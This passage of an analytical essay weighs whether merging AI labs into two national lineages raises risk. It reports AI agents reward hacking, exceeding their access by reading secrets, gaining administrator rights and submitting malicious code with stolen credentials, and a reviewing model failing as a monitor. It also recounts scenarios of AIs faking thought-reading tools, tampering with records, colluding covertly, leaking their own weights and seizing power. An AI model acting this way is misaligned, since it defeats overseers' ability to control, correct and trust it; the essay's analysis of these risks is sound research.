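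Shared training methods are a more direct reason for concern. Developers in both countries use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A model can learn to earn the reward in a way the developer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI says all current frontier language models do this.

Its review of the training behind the Hugging Face incident shows how the process works. OpenAI had asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent used a flaw in the set-up to reach the hidden program and copied it exactly. Training rewarded the copy, so the behaviour became more likely. Over one of the training runs, agents probed out-of-bounds parts of their environment more often. Any developer in either bloc that rewards finished tasks on a large scale could get the same result.

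*Distillation and hidden traits.* Distillation could also make the two lineages more alike. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on traits through text that has nothing to do with them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by telling it to love owls.
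2. Have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. Train a "student" model on those responses.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

In the original experiment, the student named owls as its favourite animal in over 60 percent of answers, up from 12 percent. The researchers also used a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Its student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

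Hidden transmission between the blocs seems unlikely, however. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when the teacher and student start from different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a single direction in the student's internal activity. Removing that direction from the trained student suppresses the trait, and adding it to an untrained copy reproduces it. The teacher's outputs seem to carry traces that only a near-identical model can pick up. A Chinese developer that trains a model from scratch on American models' outputs should therefore mostly avoid transferring hidden traits.

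The danger is greater within one lineage, where developers often use a large model to train smaller or later versions of itself. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* points out that it isn't clear whether traits would survive several rounds of this. Testing the student for the teacher's known flaw may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences in a small Qwen model and found that a teacher's preference for one colour could raise the student's preference for a different colour by more than it raised the student's preference for the teacher's colour.

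The effect may matter less in practice than these results suggest. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If that is right, ordinary large-scale training would be much less susceptible to it. Researchers are still checking how general the effect is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the experiment on three small open models, using number lists and chess moves as the unrelated text, and includes control students trained on the output of ordinary models.

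Distillation can also pass on bad behaviour that is visible in the training data. If the teacher's answers include cheating on a programming task, the student can learn to cheat by imitation, whatever weights it started from. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would filter synthetic training data more strictly and run alignment tests on models it uses as teachers.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. OpenAI, Google and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, have also condemned the practice, and the White House has issued a memo about it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to act against them, and its essay does not break the accounts down by laboratory. But a former ByteDance researcher,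 cited in the essay, also said that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data.

Anthropic also says that Chinese labs use American models as tools in their own AI research. This could make the lineages more alike even without distillation, since an American model might write the training code or design the training tasks for a Chinese model.

The lineages already clearly differ in their safeguards. In CAISI tests cited by Anthropic, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. But this result concerns only refusals, and two models that differ greatly in what they refuse could still share a tendency to deceive their graders.

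The lineages might become more independent after a merger, because Chinese developers would probably have fewer American outputs to distil. Each side would also publish less of its research, and their methods could diverge. But both would still rely on reinforcement learning, and I think this is a stronger reason than distillation to expect them to fail together.

If one bloc stole the other's weights, the two lineages would no longer be independent, as happens for a time in *AI 2027* after the theft of Agent-2. On the numbers above, there would be a 30 percent chance that both blocs' systems were misaligned and no chance that only one was.

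In its complaint, Anthropic objects to harvested outputs, smuggled chips and access to data centres abroad, but doesn't accuse any Chinese laboratory of stealing weights. The Hugging Face incident suggests that such theft is feasible. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. A foreign intelligence service might have found a similar route.

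Forethought thinks that centralising American AI development is more likely to stop less capable thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China. If so, a single American project would reduce the number of groups that could misuse its model, but would do less to keep the two lineages independent.

### What a bloc loses without domestic rivals

When several developers work in one country, people can give the same task to different models and examine the cases where the answers disagree. They can also tell whether a problem is specific to one company or comes from a method that all the developers use. For example, reports of improvised message boards at more than one company suggest that the cause goes beyond a mistake at OpenAI. A bloc with one lineage could find a flaw and still not know whether it came from the developer's own mistake or from a common method.

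METR's investigation illustrates what it is like to have no independent model to turn to. The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive.

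Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also joined the attack, so METR could not rule out that its analyst was misleading it, although METR noticed no lies. In a bloc with one lineage, every large investigation would have this problem. A model from another company would have been a better but imperfect check. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

The victim reported the break-in, so the incident doesn't show that rival developers would notice a problem first. A bloc with one lineage would still have victims, but a company that depended on a state project, and perhaps worked for it, might hesitate to publish what had happened. The government could also classify the details.

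Staff would also have fewer ways to raise the alarm. A researcher who thinks a company is ignoring a warning can now resign, speak publicly and find work at a competitor. In a single national project, a researcher who resigned might have to leave the field, and disclosing classified information is a crime. American law lets intelligence staff complain to inspectors general and congressional committees, which might work if the officials receiving a complaint could understand it and were independent of the project. Chinese researchers would probably have no comparable way to complain.

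Outside investigators already depend on the goodwill of the company they are investigating. OpenAI invited METR and gave it far more data after the first visit. But METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text. That pressure would be stronger if only one organisation were left to investigate and the government ran it.

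The other bloc's lineage would then be the only frontier lineage with a separate origin. Each side could in principle compare its system with the other's, but neither would have much reason to trust what the other told it or to give a rival access to its own system.

### What one project might gain

A merged project could correct a flaw throughout its bloc at once, because all the bloc's institutions would get their models from it. If it published no weights, it could also withdraw a dangerous model completely.

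A merged American project might also have more time. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of incidents like this one and, according to The Decoder, estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Based on the figures used earlier for *AI 2027*, merging the American companies would add a little over four months to the country's lead. That might be enough for one thorough investigation and a retraining run, if the project were willing to use the time that way. Its willingness would depend on how hard the two blocs were racing.

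Whether the extra time is worth the lost diversity depends on how much of the risk the lineages share. With the common cause in the table, the chance that all lineages are misaligned is 20 percent for six lineages and 21 percent for two. If the extra time cut the chance of the common cause from 20 to 18 percent, the figure for two lineages would fall to about 19 percent, lower than for six. If the lineages were independent, the extra time would have to cut each one's risk from 30 to 2.7 percent for two lineages to match six. People who think that today's training methods are the main danger therefore have some reason to prefer fewer, slower projects, while those who worry more about one company's particular mistakes should want to keep its rivals.

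## What could happen if one or both of the two AIs were misaligned?

If both AIs were misaligned, no system of comparable ability would be on humanity's side, and the two would have good reason to work together against human control. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the chance that both are misaligned is 9 percent if the lineages become misaligned independently and 21 percent if they share a cause. If only one were misaligned, the outcome would depend on how much compute and military power the aligned one had, and on how much harm the other could threaten.

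All this assumes AIs that are much better than people at research, hacking and persuasion. A weaker misaligned AI could still do great damage, but its developer could probably switch it off. The most detailed accounts are two fictional scenarios by the AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* and the later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). They are useful here because a reader can check the assumption behind each step.

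### Both AIs are aligned

An aligned AI does what its overseers intend, so a lot depends on who they are. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the written rules for OpenBrain's AI seem to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. A few executives and officials consider using the AI to seize power, perhaps by adding hidden instructions that would make it loyal to them. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President, stops them, because the full committee must approve any change to the rules and every member can read the others' conversations with the AI.

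People outside the committee have little power to resist it. A ruler normally needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but an AI that did their jobs would not refuse. Their main protection is disagreement among the people in charge. In the scenario, both American parties get equal access to AI campaign advice, partly because some committee members might otherwise go to the press. Chinese citizens would have no opposition party or free press. An AI that faithfully served the Communist Party could therefore make its rule almost impossible to challenge.

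Even without a power grab, two obedient AIs could leave people badly off, a kind of outcome that AI researcher Andrew Critch calls multipolar failure. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, companies automate their management because those that don't are outcompeted. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too fast for regulators or even their own boards to follow. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. No single system takes over, and each AI may be doing roughly what its company asked.

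Having one lineage per bloc would not rule this out, because thousands of competing companies could run on the same model. It would make slowing down easier, since a government could change the behaviour of all of them through one developer. But the government would have to want to, and a country that kept people in charge of its factories might fall behind one that didn't. Two aligned AIs would at least give their governments honest warnings about where the competition was heading, so the case where both are aligned is the most hopeful of the four for human survival.

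### Only the Chinese AI is misaligned

The slowdown ending is a worked example of this case. It begins with both AIs misaligned, and OpenBrain then replaces its own.

| Step | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain cuts the links between copies of its model, Agent-4, and questions them separately. They contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts the model down. | The copies can't agree on a cover story, and Agent-4 doesn't escape or fight back |
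| By January 2028, OpenBrain has an aligned replacement, Safer-2, whose reasoning people can read. | Readable reasoning reveals bad goals, and researchers can correct them in about three months |
| OpenBrain regains the lead. By February its AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. | Five times as much compute makes up for the lost time |
| Washington warns Beijing that its new model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offers tests. Beijing runs them itself, and DeepCent-2 passes. | Beijing won't show Americans the weights, and DeepCent-2 can sabotage tests on computers it helps to secure |
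| DeepCent-2 secretly offers a deal to OpenBrain's latest model, Safer-4. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. | DeepCent-2 prefers a certain small share to a fight it would probably lose |
| Both countries sign a peace treaty and install chips that run only Consensus-1, an AI that the two systems designed to enforce their deal. | Both AIs can trust Consensus-1, and neither side attacks while the chips are being replaced |

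The American government can resist in this case because it has an honest adviser and half the world's AI compute. Safer-4 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. The Chinese leadership could also have resisted, since it controls the data centres, but by then it trusts DeepCent-2 more than it trusts Washington.

China's government loses the most. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China, and it would let Safer-4 replace the government with an American puppet state in return for a few extra percent of the resources in space. A government in Beijing that expected this would have a reason to make sure its own AI was aligned, even if it cared only about staying in power.

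The weakest assumption is probably that researchers can align a superhuman AI in three months. If alignment took a year, DeepCent would pull ahead, and the aligned AI would bargain from the weaker position. Beijing's refusal to believe the warning seems much more realistic, because a rival would have good reason to invent one.

### Could an aligned AI copy whatever a misaligned one did?

Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 divide space roughly according to their power. Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect outcomes like this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He considered the assumption that, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources and aligned AI could use a similar strategy to gain a similar amount. The name comes from a proof that the second player in board games such as Hex can't have a winning strategy,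 because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 10 percent of the world's resources and aligned AIs control the other 90 percent. If the aligned AIs split their resources into nine equal shares and use each to copy the misaligned AI's strategy, none of the ten shares can expect to do better than the others. Each then ends up with about a tenth of the influence, and people keep 90 percent. The aligned AIs only have to be as capable as the misaligned one and start with more resources.

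The argument works only if the total amount of influence is fixed, so that one side gains whatever the other loses. War breaks this condition because it can destroy what both sides want. The argument also requires resources to be as useful to people as they are to the misaligned AI.

*When attack is easier than defence.* Suppose blocking an attack takes *k* times the resources needed to launch it. An aligned side with nine times the misaligned side's resources can block everything only if *k* is no more than nine. For an engineered pandemic, *k* could be far higher, since the attacker needs one laboratory and the defender has to protect billions of people. When OpenBrain asks Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it describes how to make and release a "mirror life" organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If an aligned AI retaliated with the same attack, it would kill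 the people it was meant to protect. It would have to find the laboratory before the release, or deter the attack by threatening something the misaligned AI valued.

A misaligned AI might survive a catastrophe in a few protected data centres and rebuild with robots, while people need food, clean air and time. It can therefore threaten to kill everybody, and an aligned AI has no equivalent threat to make. In the AI Futures Project scenario, two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and the Chinese model Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over, yet they negotiate rights to 75 percent of space. If they value space in proportion to its size, they should accept any share above 10 percent rather than fight. People care much more about survival than about owning a second galaxy, so they might give up most of space to avoid a one in ten chance of extinction. Any share between 10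 percent and the most that people would give up is better for both sides than war, and the misaligned AIs get a large one because they fear destruction less.

A misaligned AI with influence over a state's weapons and industry would be much stronger than its compute suggested. In *AI 2027*, China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but it has an army, nuclear missiles and an enormous manufacturing industry. An aligned American AI might have similar weapons, but using them would not bring back destroyed American cities. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 force a settlement without having compromised any country's nuclear command systems. They would presumably have demanded more if they had compromised them, which is a good reason for both governments to keep AI out of those systems.

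An aligned AI might also be slower to act. AI Futures Project points out that developers train their AIs to avoid causing harm and to ask permission before important decisions, while a misaligned AI can break the law whenever it helps. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, a critic argued that an AI that respects its users' wishes can't copy a strategy they are unable to understand. Christiano replied that the AI could acquire money, knowledge and other flexible resources while keeping people in control of them, even if people didn't work out every plan themselves. His answer works well for a long competition over wealth and influence, but less well for a crisis that lasts a few days.

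The aligned AI has its own advantages, because it doesn't have to keep a false story consistent and people will help it if they work out which AI is telling the truth.

### Only the American AI is misaligned

If only the American AI were misaligned, people would have to rely on an aligned Chinese AI with much less compute. With the compute shares in *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI would have about 10 percent of the world total and the American project would have 50 percent after a merger. Even if China could copy every American move, as strategy stealing assumes, it could expect to keep only a small share of influence over the future, and the Chinese government would decide how to use that share.

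China's other resources are its nuclear weapons and its ability to warn people. Its AI might recognise what the American one was doing before any American did, but a Chinese warning would run into the same problem as Washington's in the slowdown ending, because an American president would suspect a trick to make the United States stop while it was winning. The warning would probably need to come with evidence that American researchers could check without using their own AI, and they might not have the skill or time.

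The AI Futures Project scenario describes what an extra American lineage could contribute. Three American companies are within a month of each other, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned, while Elaris Labs' Elara-3 is aligned. The President orders the two models to examine each other, and they devise and run hundreds of tests over a week. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3. But officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, shut it down, and move most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

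A bloc with one lineage would have no Elara-3 to run the tests or take over the work. Officials would have to choose between a model they suspected and an older one from the same family, while China kept advancing. In *AI 2027*, the committee facing this choice votes six to four in both endings, but for a different option in each.

Shutting the model down might not be enough either. Kokotajlo calls it a flaw in *AI 2027* that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". In the later scenario, Agent-4 expects to be caught, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. After China stops using it too, it leaks its weights online and offers its services to dozens of governments. The United States threatens sanctions and offers access to Elara-3, but more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using Agent-4. They can run it themselves, whereas Elara-3 would leave them dependent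 on Washington.

This problem would be worse with two lineages than with many. The fewer countries that have a frontier AI, the more governments might take in a rogue one. American officials in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) worry that a rogue AI could ally with a foreign enemy. The scenario compares such an AI to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital and came back to conquer it with an army of mostly local allies.

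Several people found parts of the later scenario hard to believe. Kokotajlo thought events moved a bit too fast and ended a bit too well, although he takes the pattern seriously because similar things often happen in the exercises his team runs. In the story, a model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software and four patients die, which turns the public against AI and prepares the government to act against Agent-4. One reader doubted that the government would react so strongly, and guessed that such a shift would take around 10,000 deaths and that the resulting policy would probably be bad. If so, a misaligned American AI would have much more time to make itself indispensable.

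Another reader thought the scenario should name the real companies, since each has behaved differently and the result could depend on which one was ahead. That seems especially important for a bloc with a single lineage, where one company's culture would affect everyone.

### Both AIs are misaligned

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and neither government ever has an aligned AI to turn to.

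| Step | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. | An AI with 300,000 fast copies can control its successor's goals, although its own developers couldn't control its goals |
| Agent-5 wins officials' trust with useful work and a fake tool for reading its thoughts. | Only weaker models and Agent-4 are checking on it |
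| In early 2028, DeepCent-2 realises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to help each other. | They can communicate unnoticed, and their different goals are compatible |
| Each AI tells its own generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both countries let AI run weapons and robot factories. | Fear of the rival outweighs fear of the AI |
| In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace both AIs with Consensus-1. | People can't tell that Consensus-1 serves the old AIs' goals |
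| In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. | It no longer needs human workers, and no rival AI remains |

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, people can resist only near the beginning. Agent-5 considers a coup in December 2027 but decides against it because people could probably still shut it down. That month, two months after the committee's vote, is probably the last in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. A year later, the robot factories are making a million robots a month, and officials on both sides have come to depend on their AIs.

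The arms race speeds up the takeover by giving both AIs factories and weapons that their governments would not have handed over in peacetime. The peace treaty then removes the risk that the weapons will be used against the AIs. The governments might not have built the weapons if they had distrusted each other less, and they might not have signed the treaty if they had distrusted their own AIs more.

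*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, uses the Scramble for Africa to illustrate what can happen when several technologically superior powers compete over a weaker population. The European powers were rivals, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African rulers. Ethiopia, however, used the rivalry to buy rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. People might likewise play two misaligned AIs off against each other, if they had something to offer the AIs and realised in time that the AIs were misaligned.

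### Would two AIs collude more easily than many?

A plot would be easier to keep secret between two AIs than among many. Suppose a misaligned AI needs the cooperation of every other frontier lineage that could expose it, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting the approach. With one other lineage, the chance of exposure is 10 percent. With nine others, as there were in September 2026 on the twelve-month count, it is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61 percent. Aligned lineages would be far more likely to report the approach, so the real difference could be larger. Having more lineages helps less if several share a flaw that makes them all keep quiet.

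Two misaligned AIs would also face the same obstacle, since people could shut down or retrain either of them. Neither would have to share the gains from cooperating with a third party. None of the agents in OpenAI's July incident told a human, but they were copies of closely related models, so the incident is weaker evidence about AIs from different developers.

*The two AIs can't trust each other's promises.* Each would do best by cooperating until it was strong enough to seize power alone, and then betraying the other. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 deal with this by mixing hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout DeepCent's work, so that neither can easily do without the other. Later, neither can take over alone, so neither would gain by betraying the other.

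A lasting deal needs something stronger, so both scenarios end with Consensus-1. AI Futures Project compares it to a government, which people who don't trust their neighbours agree to obey because it can punish theft. But each AI has to be sure that Consensus-1 will treat it fairly, and even these AIs aren't entirely confident that they have given it the right goals. They also need nearly a year to make enough of the special chips. For the first few months, the treaty depends on shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the servers then let inspectors check that nobody is training AI, and the data centres gradually come back online. Either side could cheat during that year, and AI Futures Project admits that the deal could plausibly collapse into world war.

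*Their goals differ.* AIs with different goals can still strike a bargain if both mainly want resources that can be divided. Agent-4 and Deep-2 agree on a two-to-one split because Deep-2 has more compute and the trust of a stronger government. A bargain would be much harder if either AI wanted to be the only power left or expected to become strong enough that it didn't need to share. In the race ending, Agent-5 is far more capable than DeepCent-2, so it is unclear why it compromises. The most likely reason is that DeepCent-2 could expose it or turn China's weapons against it.

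*Both governments are watching.* AIs in two national projects with strict security would have less routine contact than commercial AIs that do business with each other every day, which makes a secret agreement harder to start. They could still pass messages through public text or diplomacy. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 writes public text containing euphemisms that only Safer-4 understands. At the summit, some of the Americans wear earpieces connected to Safer-4 and the Chinese bring laptops connected to DeepCent-2, so the two systems are effectively negotiating with each other.

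The rivalry between the governments also gives each AI less to gain by betraying the other. An AI might expose the other to win its own government's trust, but the other government would probably dismiss the accusation as propaganda, and the accused AI could reveal what it knew in return. Betrayal would be a greater threat to a plotting AI if the two governments had agreed in advance how to test such accusations, using people and equipment that neither AI controlled.

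## Would two state-backed projects race harder or find it easier to stop?

Two governments could probably agree to stop more easily than ten companies could, because each would control its whole side and have fewer sites to open to inspectors. Until they agreed, though, they would have strong reasons to race, and each would offer the other a single target to attack. Whether they raced or stopped would depend mainly on how much each government feared the other's success and whether it could check what the other was doing.

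### A race in which safety slows a team down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

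A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

In the model's equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut only hurts the team if it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

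The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses all three formulas with µ = 1.

| What teams know | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 72% | 56% | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

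Two teams are safer than five in every row because each is more likely to win and so to suffer from its own recklessness. Hostility raises the risk because it makes losing worse. But five teams are safer than two if µ is large and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a field of five is less likely to have a weak winner. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

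Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk compared with complete ignorance. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that learns its rival is close will cut precautions to stay ahead. When hostility is high, knowing everyone's capability can be worse than knowing only one's own. For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 42 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second. When hostility is low, the order can reverse, as in the second column of the table, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

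If both states took over their labs, there would be fewer teams but probably more hostility between them. Going from five teams at *e* = 0.5 to two at *e* = 1 lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent in the top row but leaves it at 67 percent in the bottom row. Some of the extra hostility would come from the mergers themselves, because they remove the rivals each lab minds losing to least. An American lab that loses to another American lab still lives under the same government.

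The number of teams could fall from ten to two rather than from five to two, since ten lineages were within a year of the frontier in September 2026. In the top row, hostility would have to rise fivefold to cancel that larger fall. But the model stops at *e* = 1, and governments may be more hostile than that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat by a rival as worse than the risk of nuclear war. If the top-row formula still held at *e* = 2.5, two teams would face the same 80 percent risk as five teams at *e* = 1.

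A state takeover would also change what each side knows about the other. Labs now publish benchmark scores, while state projects would hide them and spies would try to find them. We can't tell from the model whether that would leave the two sides better or worse informed. The model also doesn't let teams attack each other or agree to stop, which are the main ways two governments could act differently from ten companies.

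### What two projects would make easier

Ten developers would need trust within 45 pairs, whereas two governments would need it within only one. A government can also promise only what it controls, so Beijing has little reason to accept Washington's promise to limit AI training if five of six American companies could ignore it. However, Washington could solve this without merging the companies. The June export order showed how quickly it can make a company switch off its models, and licences for large training runs could bind all six companies to a treaty.

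Fewer projects would also mean fewer sites to inspect. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on arms control research, which finds that treaties work best when inspectors can tell a weapon from similar civilian technology and the technology isn't integrated into the economy. The paper argues that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every mental task, would meet both conditions. It would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nobody would be using its product yet.

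A bloc with one lineage could easily fail to meet the second condition. The data centres that trained its next model might also run the current one for the army and the banks, so a foreign inspector checking on training would also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping training chips apart from the chips that run military AI. This would be fairly cheap if a government did it before building the site, but expensive afterwards.

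A single project would remove the pressure from domestic rivals, though pressure from abroad could rise or fall. Forethought thinks China might speed up in response to an American project, but that a larger American lead could reduce racing.

International relations theory offers a more general reason for optimism. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, Waltz (1964) argued that two great powers are less likely to fight a major war than several are. He reasoned that each knows who the threat is and watches it constantly, and that neither depends on allies that might desert it or drag it into a war. The main evidence is a single case, the Cold War, and nuclear weapons may explain the absence of a major war better than the number of powers does. Other pairs of dominant powers, such as Athens and Sparta or Rome and Carthage, did fight ruinous wars.

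Even if Waltz was right, his argument gives little support to merging labs, because it concerns the number of leading states, and AI has two whether each has one developer or six. He also conceded in later work that two powers tend to overreact to each other. He considered this a lesser evil than the miscalculations that occur among many powers, since overreaction mostly costs money and leads to limited wars. In an AI race, overreaction could mean skipping safety tests on a system nobody can control, which would be much worse.

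### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept two premises from people who want the United States to race: that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that racing is reckless if these premises are true.

If both assumptions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have no reason to race either. America might hide the project, but its buildings, electricity use and staff would probably give it away. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

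The military advantage also depends on very fast progress, because slow progress would let rivals keep up or step in early. People would find it hardest to keep control of the AI when progress is fast. If they did keep control, a handful of them would hold a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over foreign ones.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from weaker premises. It warns that a country could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI.

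| Premise | Katzke and Futerman | Rendall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage | Assume it | Think it possible, and cite doubts |
| Governments understand this | Assume it | Doubt it, since officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction |
| A rival would attack to prevent it | Think the risk is significant | Find it hard to imagine between nuclear powers, unless AI was visibly improving itself very fast |
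| The two countries are already racing | Think it was not yet American policy in 2024 | Think it far from clear, and that China doesn't seem to be |
| They could agree to hold back | Think imperfect verification would be enough | Are less sure, and see more hope in sharing safety research |

How well governments understand superintelligence, which is disputed, affects the chances of both war and a treaty. Officials who think superintelligence is science fiction won't bomb a data centre or sign a treaty to prevent it. A state that had just merged all its labs would presumably take superintelligence seriously. Two national projects would therefore bring the world closer to Katzke and Futerman's premises than it is now, and make both war and a treaty more likely.

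Rendall and colleagues have a good case that China wasn't racing when they wrote. Chinese labs publish many of their best models, and Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. A government in an all-out race would be unlikely to allow either. Beijing's travel restrictions on AI researchers are weak evidence that China was racing. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could start one, and a merger backed by Washington would do far more than talk to persuade Beijing that the US was racing.

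### Would each side hold back if the other did?

Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and prefers to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

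The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50 percent sure its rival would stop too. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of 0, it would need to be 58 percent sure. A frightened government's payoffs would probably be closer to these. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. If Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, it will build. Inspections could change that decision by lowering the estimated chance that China will build one to below 10 percent.

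Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue against racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but their scores show how fragile the case against racing can be. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore gains a state nothing if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and that treaties and threats can change the scores. They also note that human extinction, which their scores leave out, may be worse than a rival's dominance.

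Their best argument is that racing leaves less time for safety work. If a race makes AI develop twice as fast, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. Much safety work also consists of testing whether a developer should stop, which is of little use if the developer won't. Two projects could do better or worse than ten companies here, because a government could order a halt across its whole bloc but would have to do so while its only serious rival carried on.

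### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments won't need to trust each other much, because each can sabotage the other's project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war it couldn't survive. They argue that a state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate everybody else, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Other states therefore have a reason to stop any rival from building one, and a state that expects this won't try.

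The possible attacks form a ladder:

1. Spying on a project's staff and communications.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missile strikes on data centres or power plants.
5. Threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

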